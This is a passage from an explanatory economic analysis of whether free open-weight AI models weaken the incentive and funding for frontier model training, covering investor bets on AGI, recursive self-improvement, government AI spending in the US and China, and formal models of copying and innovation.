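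If cheap models set off a building boom and demand then disappoints, frontier companies could rent the spare chips cheaply for training. During a shortage, though, training competes with paying customers for chips. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha, describes an "Inference Trap" in which a better model attracts so many users that its developer has to limit their usage, raise prices, or take chips away from training.

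In the invented example, serving a million tokens costs the company $4 and brings in $10 before the free rival arrives and $5 afterwards. Using the chips for training instead therefore costs the company half as much in lost sales. But if the next model also has to sell at $5, its margin over serving costs falls from $6 to $1 per million tokens. The reward for training then falls by about 83%, while the sales lost by diverting the chips fall by only 50%.

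### Scaling up and spreading out

Additional computing power can go into training more capable models or running more copies of existing ones. Open weights clearly help with running more copies.

Most of the world's AI computing power is already outside the frontier companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference combined. Total spending on data centers could therefore keep rising for years even if the largest training runs stopped growing.

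Wider use of AI may still help companies develop better models. Thompson points out that whoever runs inference also collects data on how people use the model, and that this data can improve the next one. A frontier company that cuts its prices to win more users would get more of this data in return. But when a customer runs an open model on its own chips, the customer keeps the data, which Thompson says is one reason Microsoft is so keen to help companies do so.

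## The case that investors are paying for AGI, not for today's margins

Joshua Achiam's objection assumes that investors judge a training run by the profit they expect from the next model. Some may be looking much further ahead. A company that built AGI could sell a substitute for most human intellectual work, and even a small chance of owning part of that company could be worth more than all the profit from today's models. People who see frontier investment this way expect free models to do little to slow it, because lower prices for current models would barely change the value of that chance.

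### What companies have told investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's post about its dispute with Elon Musk, its leaders started calculating in early 2017 how much computing power AGI might require, and realized they would need billions of dollars a year. They did not think a nonprofit could raise that much, so they concluded they needed a for-profit company.

In 2019, OpenAI had little idea how it would make money. At a public event that year, the journalist Connie Loizos asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, how it planned to earn revenue. He replied that OpenAI had never earned any and had no plans to. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to work out how to give them a return. The audience laughed, but the AI Now Institute (2024), which quotes the exchange, writes that Altman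 was serious.

OpenAI later warned investors on its website that they could lose all their money and should think of an investment as a donation, as heise online reported in *Investments are donations*. The company added that it might never make a profit and that nobody could be sure what role money would play once AGI existed.

Altman also said in 2020 that if OpenAI succeeded, maybe it could "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. (In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach.) He thought it would certainly not be okay for one group of investors to own all that value.

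These remarks date from before OpenAI had much to sell, and Altman had an obvious reason to make the potential payoff sound large. The share filings of 2026 are more sober, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in them. But SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had acquired his AI company xAI in February, still put its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion in its filing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*. A company's total addressable market is the revenue it could earn if it won every possible customer.

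AI accounts for 93% of that estimate, or $26.5 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The largest part is $22.7 trillion of AI for businesses (Oman Observer, *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI*). That is about 15 times what businesses outside China spend on software each year, which the technology analyst Ben Bajarin puts at almost $1.5 trillion (quoted in Fried, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, 2026). It is hard to see how AI could bring in that much unless it did a large part of the work that businesses now pay people to do.

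SpaceX's AI business is tiny by comparison. Its AI unit, which includes the social network X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The whole company lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and it wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion, about 94 times that revenue. Part of that valuation was a bet on rockets, satellites and Musk, but investors who paid close to that price were not paying for current profits.

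In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX cautions investors not to rely too heavily on its market estimates. Such estimates are also a poor guide to profit because they depend on prices. If competition from open models cut the price of AI work by 90%, the same amount of work would bring in a tenth of the revenue.

In its October filing, Anthropic focused more on how it would reach advanced AI. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for having AI models build and train their own successors. By his account, Anthropic claims that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves this.

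Yet investors who commented on the filing mostly gave ordinary business reasons for buying or avoiding the shares. Tomasz Tunguz told Fried that the case for a very high valuation was Anthropic's fast growth, high margin and operating profit. His case against it was the company's computing bills and the risk that customers might leave. Bajarin was excited about how much businesses spend on software. So there is good evidence that these companies' founders are betting on something like AGI, but much less evidence that their investors are.

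### The arithmetic of the bet

Suppose a company has a 5% chance of building AGI, that AGI would be worth $20 trillion, and that the company could keep half of this. That chance is worth $500 billion (5% of $10 trillion). If the company's existing products are worth another $50 billion and a free rival halves their value, shareholders lose $25 billion, or less than 5% of the company's total value. An investor who believes in the AGI bet can therefore largely ignore falling margins.

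But a rival that can copy today's models within months may be able to copy AGI too. If a close follower halves the company's share of the prize, the bet is worth only $250 billion. That loss is ten times the loss on existing products. The share may fall by more than half if the follower publishes its weights, since competing hosts would push the price towards the cost of inference.

| When AGI arrives | Share of the prize the company keeps | Value of a 5% chance |
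|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | 50% | $500 billion |
| A close follower halves the company's share | 25% | $250 billion |
| Anyone can host a free model that is nearly as good | 5% | $50 billion |

An investor who is paying for AGI should therefore care a great deal about open models, though for a different reason from an investor who is paying for this year's profits. The AGI investor should care how closely open models follow the frontier, because that gives some indication of how soon a copy of AGI would appear.

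These figures give the value of the whole bet, but a company deciding whether to pay for another training run has to consider how much that run would add. Suppose the run costs $80 billion and raises the chance of success from 5% to 6%. If the company expects to keep half of the prize, the extra percentage point is worth $100 billion, so the run is a good investment. If a close follower would reduce that value to $50 billion, the run loses money. The company could still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars when it decided to stop scaling up.

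This kind of investment is hard to deter because nobody can measure the chance of success or the size of the prize. An investor who sees a strong open model can fully offset the expected loss to a close follower by deciding that AGI would be worth $40 trillion instead of $20 trillion, and nobody can show that the new estimate is wrong. Doubts can spread just as easily. Lowering the estimated chance of success from 5% to 2.5% halves the expected payoff, as a close follower would.

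A company might also keep less of the value of AGI for reasons other than competition from open models. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could decide to share much of the value of AGI even if no rival forced them to.

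### Could self-improving AI make a short lead permanent?

Copying would be much less of a threat to the bet on AGI if the leading company could secure a permanent advantage. The usual reason for expecting this is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company with the best AI would then also have the best automated researchers, which might extend its lead until nobody could catch up.

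AI already does a lot of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. In September 2026 it said that AI systems were increasingly able to build future versions of themselves (CNA, *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves*, 2026). In a post that month on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

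*即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude worked on an AI safety problem. The agents came up with their own hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers closed in a week. People still chose which problems to work on and judged whether to trust the results.

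Anthropic says it has not reached full self-improvement, which may never happen. But its co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Even if Clark is right, faster research would not necessarily make a lead last longer. Suppose an open developer is six months behind when the leader's AI makes its research four times as fast. Over the next six months, the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old pace, while the follower makes six and reaches the point where the leader sped up. If the follower's own AI then speeds up its research fourfold too, it falls no further behind. The leader is ahead by what used to be two years of progress, but each new capability still becomes free six months after the leader introduces it.

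The leader could probably charge far more during those six months, because the gap between the two models would be much larger. It might also use its temporary advantage to secure scarce chips or tie customers into long contracts. But the lead would become permanent only if something stopped the follower from speeding up when its turn came.

A shortage of computing power might keep followers from catching up with the leader. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, as 智东西 summarizes it, computing power alone determines how fast research goes. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers because it lacked chips, so it could not run nearly as many automated researchers as OpenAI. If Moonshot only doubled its research speed while the leader quadrupled its own, it would fall behind by another two months of old-speed progress every month. This is the strongest argument that a leader could pull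 away, but it applies mainly to followers that are short of chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have to worry about each other. The leader would also have to keep buying huge numbers of chips, which would make it more dependent on investors than before.

Secrecy could also help, because a company could keep its best model for its own research, and rivals cannot distill a model they cannot use. Distillation may already be common. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms, and that some outside experts attribute much of that revenue to distillation. But a company that withholds its best model gives up the revenue from selling it, and rivals could still make the same discoveries themselves.

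In another of Anthropic's scenarios, progress levels off, either because more chips and data do not produce the judgment of a top researcher or because chips and electricity run short. The leader would reach that limit first, and its followers would then catch up.

Anthropic's warning that it will lose if it fails to close the loop also suggests that it expects rivals to close it. Self-improvement could well leave developers with few chips far behind, but it is a much stronger claim that one company could make a lead of a few months permanent. An investor who gave this a 20% chance, and otherwise expected a close follower, would value the invented bet at $300 billion. That is $50 billion more than if a follower were certain, and $200 billion less than if there were none.

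### Staying in business until the payoff

A company that goes bankrupt in 2029 earns nothing for its shareholders from AGI in 2031. Suppose the payoff is five years away and the company has a 10% chance each year of running out of money. Its chance of lasting five years is 59%, so the $500 billion bet is worth $295 billion. If lower margins raise the yearly risk to 20%, its chance of lasting falls to 33% and the bet is worth $164 billion. A close follower would halve that to $82 billion.

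Today's margins matter even to an investor who cares only about AGI, because they help keep the company in business. They matter most to a company with large fixed costs, such as Anthropic, which has told investors to expect slower revenue growth, possibly much slower, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Google could wait much longer for AGI because its advertising business would still cover its costs.

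If Anthropic failed, another company could buy its models and hire its researchers, so the failure would probably harm frontier research less than it harmed shareholders. But investors who foresee the risk of losing their money will demand better terms.

Investors will also want compensation for waiting. An investor who requires a 10% annual return would pay $310 billion today for a bet worth $500 billion in five years, but only $193 billion if the payoff were ten years away. A fall in investment could therefore lead to further falls, because less money would delay AGI and the delay would make the bet worth less to the next investor.

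### Founders and public shareholders

Until recently, OpenAI and Anthropic raised money mostly from private investors who had agreed to wait. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, Anthropic filed to do the same in October, and OpenAI will probably follow in 2027, according to Parekh. Public shareholders see results every quarter and can sell on any trading day.

Other shareholders in Anthropic and SpaceX will find it hard to stop the founders from spending on AGI, though. Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust elects most of the board. At SpaceX, Musk's special shares carry ten votes each, and the company told investors that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes.

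Unhappy shareholders can make Anthropic's next training run more expensive to fund by selling their shares and driving down the price, as in Lambert's account. They cannot order the company to cancel a run.

Anthropic's investors do seem to have paid attention to its current business. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, and by late October some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from the $2 trillion they had discussed earlier, according to Parekh. Mowshowitz says estimates on prediction markets fell by only about 4% after the quarter's results, because people already knew Anthropic had been through a difficult period. If investors were paying only for AGI, one slow quarter should not matter much. But they might have taken it as a sign that a rival was more likely to reach AGI first.

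Founders tend to be more optimistic than shareholders, which slows any response to poor returns. Hetzner (2024) reported that Altman believed reaching AGI justified any cost, although he would not predict how long it would take. In the earlier hypothetical of an $80 billion training run with a close follower, an investor who thinks the run adds one percentage point to the chance of success values it at $50 billion and would cancel it. A founder who thinks it adds three points values it at $150 billion and goes ahead.

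A founder with enough votes and cash can act on the higher estimate for years, and needs other people to share that optimism only when the company has to raise money again. Frontier spending could therefore stay high long after open models had made it a bad investment in the view of most shareholders. If companies made no cuts in the months after Kimi K3, that would be little evidence about whether the slowdown argument is right.

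## The case that national rivalry would fund frontier models anyway

Some people who reject the slowdown argument expect governments to fund frontier models if investors will not. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of military and economic power. On this view, neither would let the other take a decisive lead just because free models had made frontier training unprofitable. Dean Ball also expects the state to step in, though he dreads it.

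A government can justify spending that no company could. If a new model adds $1 trillion a year to national income and the government takes a quarter of that in taxes, it gains $250 billion a year even if the developer earns nothing. It may also gain better weapons, stronger cyber defenses and independence from foreign suppliers.

A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) applies similar reasoning to China. It argues that private companies invest too little in AI because many of the benefits go to other people. In its account, a stock market bubble makes up for this in the United States, but China has none, so the state should direct bank credit and public funds to computing centers and accept wasting some of the money. By the same logic, Washington would have to step in if the American bubble burst.

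But the government in the tax example collects its $250 billion even if businesses use a free model from another country. Economic growth gives it a reason to encourage adoption. It would pay for frontier training only if it also cared about being ahead or about not depending on a rival.

### Could a free model draw a government into the race?

In an online discussion of the formal model in which open-weight AI weakens the incentive to race, one commenter argued that countries might react differently from companies. The Chinese government, for example, might think it is too far behind to catch up, and spend its money on protecting itself from other countries' AI instead. If somebody then published a strong open model, Chinese researchers could learn enough from it to get close to the frontier, and their government could decide to spend much more on AI research.

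Another participant objected that the same would be true of a company that was behind. The commenter replied that an open model makes training easier for both companies and governments, but also makes a company's own model less profitable, which matters much less to a government. In the formal model, a company's revenue depends on how much better its model is than the best free one. The two discussed how a government might instead believe that the first country to gain a certain lead over everyone else wins, because it could then defeat the others economically, culturally or militarily.

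Suppose a government values winning at $1 trillion, and a serious attempt costs $50 billion. If the government is years behind and thinks it has a 1% chance of winning, the attempt has an expected value of $10 billion, so it stays out. If a free model raises that chance to 10%, the expected value rises to $100 billion, so it makes the attempt.

The commenter had in mind a China that was learning from other countries' models. By 2026, Chinese developers were publishing models close to the frontier, and the companies under threat were American. The United States has much less to learn from a model that is behind its own. Kimi K3 might still alarm officials in Washington by making their lead look fragile, but it would not make a hopeless race winnable for them, because they are already ahead.

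### What a copyable lead is worth to a state

The commenter's argument requires a lead over everyone, including open models. If winning takes a 12-month lead and a free model always follows within six months, no country can win, and the $50 billion attempt is worth nothing. No country can lose either, because the free model keeps them all within six months of the leader. An open model therefore gives a government a good reason to enter this race only if it expects open models to stop keeping up before the decisive stage.

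Jordan makes a similar argument about theft in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and AGI would need a philanthropist to pay for it. If nobody could steal models, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong incentive to race. Jordan thinks the real world is in between, because states could almost certainly steal from the leading developers. A government with good spies can therefore steal a model cheaply instead of funding its own.

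Jordan also noticed that this reasoning predicts far less investment than actually occurs. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build AGI, even though several governments could probably have stolen the result. Its investors either had not thought about theft or did not expect it to destroy most of the value.

A state can protect its lead by keeping its best model secret and forgoing the revenue, which most companies cannot afford to do. A short lead may also be enough for some military purposes. If an intelligence agency can find flaws in a rival's software six months before anyone else, it can exploit them during those six months, even if anyone can download an equally capable model afterwards.

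Copying might even start a race. In another online exchange, a commenter imagined that China steals an American model that makes AI research ten times as fast. In this scenario, the US government secures the developer against further theft, but must also quickly build much more capable systems because China's research is now faster too.

Governments could also pay for a race they would be better off avoiding. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the competitors to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether treasure or an enemy is inside. She argues that racing hard doesn't show that speed is in the racers' interest. But governments only need to believe they have to win to fund the race, and their budgets give some idea of how strongly they believe it.

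### Public programs and private spending

The main American program is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The money goes to projects that use AI to speed up scientific research. There were 297 of these projects by October (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*), and the larger awards announced that month totaled $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). These grants are small by the standards of frontier AI.

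People also dispute how much of the money is new. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts this year's capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. At about $2 billion a day, the four companies spend as much as the Genesis commitment every two and a half days.

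Much of their spending is not for frontier training, so it is fairer to compare Genesis with what a frontier company spends on computing. Genesis's $5 billion is slightly more than Anthropic spent on computing power for training in 2025, but it would cover only four months of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing capacity.

China's government plays a larger part in its AI industry. In 2025 it launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion), which had invested in a batch of projects by October 2026, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The fund backs model developers, so it comes closer than Genesis to paying for frontier models. But the whole fund is about a ninth of what Anthropic raised in one share sale.

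China also tends to spread state money thinly. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes commitments of hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, with priority for early-stage companies. The government had used state capital similarly for solar panels and electric vehicles. Funding many competitors is a good way to lower a product's price, but it is poorly suited to paying for one enormous training run.

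The biggest sum is for data centers. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that in June 2026 officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years, mostly from government bonds and state investment funds. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centers, and local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology. That is $59 billion a year, about 8% of what the four American companies are spending in 2026.

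*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (Trivium China, 2026) calls that sum "peanuts" and notes that officials gave the same figure in January 2025, describing it as the total investment the buildout would drive. If the two figures refer to the same thing, some of the money may come from private companies.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Committed by July 2026 | Using AI in science |
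| China's national AI fund | About $9 billion | Launched in 2025 | Stakes in AI companies |
| China's draft data center plan | $295 billion | Five years | National computing network |
| Large Chinese technology companies | $139 billion | 2026 | AI infrastructure |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 | All capital expenditure, much of it for AI |

Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* reports the Chinese companies' figure, which is a forecast by the consultancy Rhodium Group. Rhodium's survey included telecommunications operators, some of them state-owned, so the figure may overlap with the data center plan. Rhodium estimates that China's buildout is 15% to 20% the size of the American one. The gap in capacity may be somewhat smaller, because labor, components and construction cost less in China.

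But some of the Chinese money has gone to the wrong equipment. In November, the Study Times, a Communist Party newspaper quoted by Radar Digital, criticized local governments for buying chips without checking what customers needed. Some of the resulting centers have chips too weak for large language models, so China risks a glut of weak chips while advanced ones remain scarce. Customers occupied only 71.4% of the racks in the country's computing centers at the end of June.

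China's long-term target is modest too. According to China Money Network's *China's Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026), the government wants to quadruple AI computing capacity by 2030. Over four years, that would mean growth of about 41% a year. Epoch AI estimated 3.4-fold growth in a single year for the world's newest Nvidia chips.

### Help that costs governments less

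Governments can also support AI companies by buying from them. US agencies had allocated about $7.2 billion to AI contracts by March 2026, according to Brookings Institution data in The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. But if frontier companies had received all of that money and earned Anthropic's 2025 gross margin of 40%, they would have had only about $2.9 billion left to spend on training.

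Cheaper electricity and faster permits make data centers cheaper to build. China plans to connect its computing network with the power grid, which Bloomberg reports could raise total investment to at least 5 trillion yuan. Its state-owned banks have also started lending to AI companies based on their computing power and token use, but Caixin Global (2026) puts the typical loan at several million yuan (roughly $1 million or less).

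Export rules can support frontier investment at almost no public cost. In July 2026 the United States relaxed them for the United Arab Emirates, a large potential site for data centers. But Yu (2026), in *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, warns that access to chips only permits construction, and that financing determines whether the capacity gets built. American limits on chip sales to China may also protect frontier companies' returns by slowing developers who would otherwise catch up.

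The hypothetical $80 billion training run shows how much government help a frontier model might need. With a close follower, the run was worth only $50 billion to the company. If cheap power and quick permits cut its cost by 10%, it would still cost $72 billion, and the company would cancel it. Without those savings, a grant of just over $30 billion would make the run worthwhile. Investors would provide the rest, but the grant alone would be more than three times the size of China's national AI fund. A policy that held back the follower could have the same effect for much less money by restoring the run's value to $100 billion.

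### What Xi Jinping asked for

On July 17, 2026, the day Ball published his post about Kimi K3, China's president opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI* (2026) reports that observers saw his decision to attend in person as a sign that AI had become part of China's broader geopolitical strategy.

In *Full text*, the transcript published by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and wanted all industries to benefit from it. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programs over five years, and promised regional centers for applying AI and access for 30 countries to China's AI weather-warning system, but none of these promises would fund a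 frontier model.

China's infrastructure plans also emphasize wide use. Zhang (2026), in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, reports that officials want to join the country's computing resources into a grid that people can use as easily as a light switch. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *China's $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) thought the data center plan would mainly benefit the economy as a whole.

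China may still want the most capable models. Xi was speaking to a foreign audience, and a leader with a secret military program would be unlikely to reveal it there. Bloomberg describes the data center plan as part of an ambition to surpass the United States. Openness also suits a country whose developers are short of chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a Chinese company that publishes its weights can benefit from computing capacity that others have paid for.

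The speech is better evidence of how China would like to compete. If its government mainly wants cheap AI in wide use, it could support developers that stay a few months behind the frontier and publish their weights. That would probably cost much less than taking the lead, and it would reduce what American companies could earn from their own models. Rivalry between the two countries would then worsen the slowdown in frontier investment, unless the US government responded with funding.

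### Whether a government would pay, and how soon

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown that it would fund frontier training at today's private scale. The US Genesis Mission is far too small. China's data center plan is large enough to matter, but it is still a draft, and hospitals, factories, local governments and other users would share its computing power.

On the other hand, neither government has needed to pay for frontier models. Private spending is at a record, and Fitzgerald thinks the four American companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them in 2027. A government has little reason to spend public money on frontier models while investors are funding them, so its current budget is weak evidence of what it would do if investors stopped. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program when it thought a rival might build an atomic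 bomb or reach the moon first.

But the bill could be very large. Replacing just a tenth of the four companies' 2026 capital expenditure would take about $73 billion a year. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, has already fallen by 70% in a year, to $62 billion, so they would have less cash to draw on if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

Ordinary public programs also move slowly. Chinese officials were still drafting the data center plan 17 months after they first published its headline figure. The White House announced the $5 billion about eight months after the Genesis Mission began. If a government needed a year to approve the money and then ordered computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic does, a new public program would take at least two years to reach full scale.

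The government could move much faster if private companies had just cut back, because it could rent idle data centers and hire researchers who were looking for work. Guaranteeing the companies' loans would be quicker still. In October 2008, Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. That is close to what the four technology companies are spending this year, although the government expected to get much of the money back.

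Congress acted quickly in 2008 because the crisis was obvious. If open models lower returns gradually, each training run might be only somewhat smaller than it would have been, and no company would have to fail. Officials might not notice the shortfall until a rival country released a better model. They would also have to defend any public funding to voters, and Semafor reports a growing public backlash in the United States against new AI infrastructure.

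## What economic models say about copying and the incentive to build the next model

How much a company would shrink its next training run depends on what it still gains from a better model when a free one is close behind. Economists have argued since at least the 1940s about the more general question of whether competition encourages or discourages innovation. More recently, a few people have built economic models of the AI case.

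### Taylor's model

In the formal model mentioned earlier, which Jessica Taylor posted in 2024, open AI models weaken a company's incentive to race. One company sells closed models to identical customers, who can instead use the best open model for free. A model that cost x to train is worth f(x) a day to each customer, and f(x) rises with x.

Suppose a model that cost c to train is worth f(c) a day to each customer. If the best open model cost x to train and the company's closed model cost more, y, a customer will pay at most f(y) − f(x) a day for the closed model, because at any higher price the free open model is a better deal. With n customers, the company can earn up to nm(f(y) − f(x)) over m days, so it earns less the better the open model is.

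That does not settle whether the company should build something better. A successor that cost z to train would sell for f(z) − f(x) a day, so replacing the old model would raise the price by

(f(z) − f(x)) − (f(y) − f(x)) = f(z) − f(y).

The open model lowers the price the company can charge for its current closed model and for the upgraded one by the same amount, so the company earns less but still gains just as much from upgrading.

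Suppose the open model is worth $1 a day to a customer, the current closed model $3 and the next one $4. Over 300 days, the company would earn $600 per customer from the current model and $900 from the next, so upgrading adds $300. If the open model were instead worth $2.50 a day, the company would earn only $150 from the current model and $450 from the next, but upgrading would still add $300.

### When the open model overtakes

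The result changes if the company expects an open model to overtake the one it sells now. Suppose somebody will publish an open model worth $3.50 on day 120. From then on, nobody will pay for a closed model worth $3. A company that has not upgraded earns $2 a day for 120 days, or $240, and then nothing. A company that upgraded at the start earns $3 a day for 120 days and 50 cents a day for the other 180, or $450 in total, so upgrading adds $210.

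| Value of the best open model from day 120 | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (no new release) | $600 | $900 | $300 |
| $2.50 | $330 | $630 | $300 |
| $3.50 | $240 | $450 | $210 |
| $3.80 | $240 | $396 | $156 |
| $4.00 | $240 | $360 | $120 |

In general, if the new open model arrives on day k and cost x′ to train, where x′ is between y and z, the gain per customer is k(f(z) − f(y)) + (m − k)(f(z) − f(x′)). An earlier or better open model reduces this gain. If the upgrade costs $180 per customer, the company will go ahead when it expects an open model worth $3.50 and cancel when it expects one worth $3.80.

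Frontier companies are usually in this situation. By most of the estimates given earlier, if a company stopped improving its model, a free model would surpass it within about six months.

In the $3.50 case, the gain from upgrading falls by 30%, but total revenue with the upgrade falls by half, from $900 to $450. The company's ability to finance training therefore falls more than its incentive to upgrade. If it can spare a third of its revenue for training, it has $150 towards a $180 upgrade that is still worth building, and needs the other $30 from investors. Nathan Lambert's two channels, lower reinvested profits and lower valuations, both matter here.

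The open release also makes the company depend more on upgrading. A company that skips the upgrade earns nothing after day 120, whereas without the release it would still earn two-thirds of what it could have earned by upgrading. This may be why companies can feel they have to race even as racing pays less.

### What the model leaves out

Taylor ignores the cost of running models because it tends to be small compared with revenue. Anthropic was an exception in 2025, spending 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue. But the omission matters little if open and closed models cost the same to run, because customers then pay that cost whichever they choose.

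The assumption that the number of customers is fixed matters more, because cheaper models could enlarge the market. That growth could restore the incentive to build the next model long before it restored the money to pay for it. In the $3.50 case, the price of the upgraded model drops from $3 to 50 cents a day on day 120. From that day on, the company would need twice as many customers for the gain from upgrading to return to $300, and six times as many for its total revenue to return to $900.

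In the economic model, customers also switch as soon as a free AI model is better value. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that real customers often buy a whole service that includes more than the weights. Bundled products, the trouble of switching, trust in a supplier's contracts and usage data can all protect a company even if anyone can match its AI model.

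Suppose these things are worth 50 cents a day to each customer. The company can charge $3.50 a day for the upgraded model before the open release and $1 afterwards, for a total of $600. Without the upgrade, it would earn $300 before the release and nothing afterwards. The gain from upgrading is back to $300, because the open model now only matches the old service. But total revenue is 43% below the $1,050 that the upgraded service would have earned with no open release.

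Taylor's assumption of a single closed company probably makes open models look more harmful than they are. If two companies sell equally good models, they undercut each other and neither can charge the full f(y) − f(x). An open model worth $3.50 would change nothing if a closed rival were already selling, at cost, a model worth $3.80. Taylor suggests that companies can avoid price wars by specializing, for example in programming, in which case her analysis applies to each specialty separately.

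Open models can also make the next closed model cheaper to build. Suppose an upgrade would have cost $250 per customer, but a technique borrowed from the open release reduces this to $200. The company would still upgrade for a gain of $210, though its profit would shrink from $50 to $10. Some developers have motives besides profit. One commenter on Taylor's post imagined a developer that wants AI progress to slow down but also wants to have the best open model. That developer would release its next model sooner if someone else published a better one.

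### Arrow and Schumpeter

In the $3.50 example, the open release affects the decision to upgrade in two opposite ways. It reduces what the company would earn without upgrading by $360 ($2 a day for 180 days), which makes the upgrade more attractive. But it reduces what the company would earn with the better model by $450 ($2.50 a day for 180 days), so the overall gain from upgrading shrinks by $90.

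In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from innovating than a newcomer with no existing profits, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace those it already earns. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and buyers want 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. A monopolist earns the most, $400, by charging $80 and selling 20 units. If a new process cuts the cost to $50, the monopolist will charge $75, sell 25 units and earn $625, so the process is worth $225 to the monopolist. In a competitive industry, the price starts at $60, buyers take 40 units and nobody makes a profit. An inventor who owns the new process can license it to the whole industry for $10 a unit and earn $400, almost twice what it is worth to the monopolist.

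Arrow deliberately set aside the problem of copying, which limits how far supporters of open models can use his result to argue that lower profits today will push frontier companies to innovate. His inventor can collect a royalty from every user, but a frontier company can't do that when an open model follows closely behind. He also wrote that the only reason to expect more innovation from a monopolist was that a monopolist might keep more of an invention's value. And his monopolist is safe from other innovators. OpenAI and Anthropic have only temporary leads, and Arrow regarded companies in that position as closer to competitive ones than to monopolists.

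Arrow's ranking can also reverse when the innovation is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make an old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* compares a monopolist who would sell both the old and new products with a company that would sell only the new one and compete with the old product's seller. The monopolist has the stronger incentive if the new product has higher quality. The monopolist can set both prices, while the other company has to win customers from a rival that may cut its price. A frontier company whose last generation of capability is available for free has to compete with a product whose price it cannot raise.

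In 1942, Joseph Schumpeter argued that large companies had done more for progress than small competitive ones. He thought an economy that makes the best use of its resources at every moment may still do worse in the long run, because people innovate to gain temporary market power. He also thought competition left companies with less money for research. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, note that this last argument assumes imperfect financial markets, since otherwise a company with a profitable idea could borrow the money or sell shares. Frontier companies can raise money, but investors will provide less of it if they expect rivals to copy the companies' models.

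Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible. Companies innovate more when a better product would win them profitable sales, and also when they can keep more of the value they create. In his view, the prospect of winning sales may hardly matter if rivals can copy quickly and well, because an innovator cannot offer customers anything better for long. The speed of copying therefore matters more than the number of competitors. Three closed companies that each keep a lead for a year could have more reason to invest than one company whose lead lasts a month.

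### When competition raises the incentive

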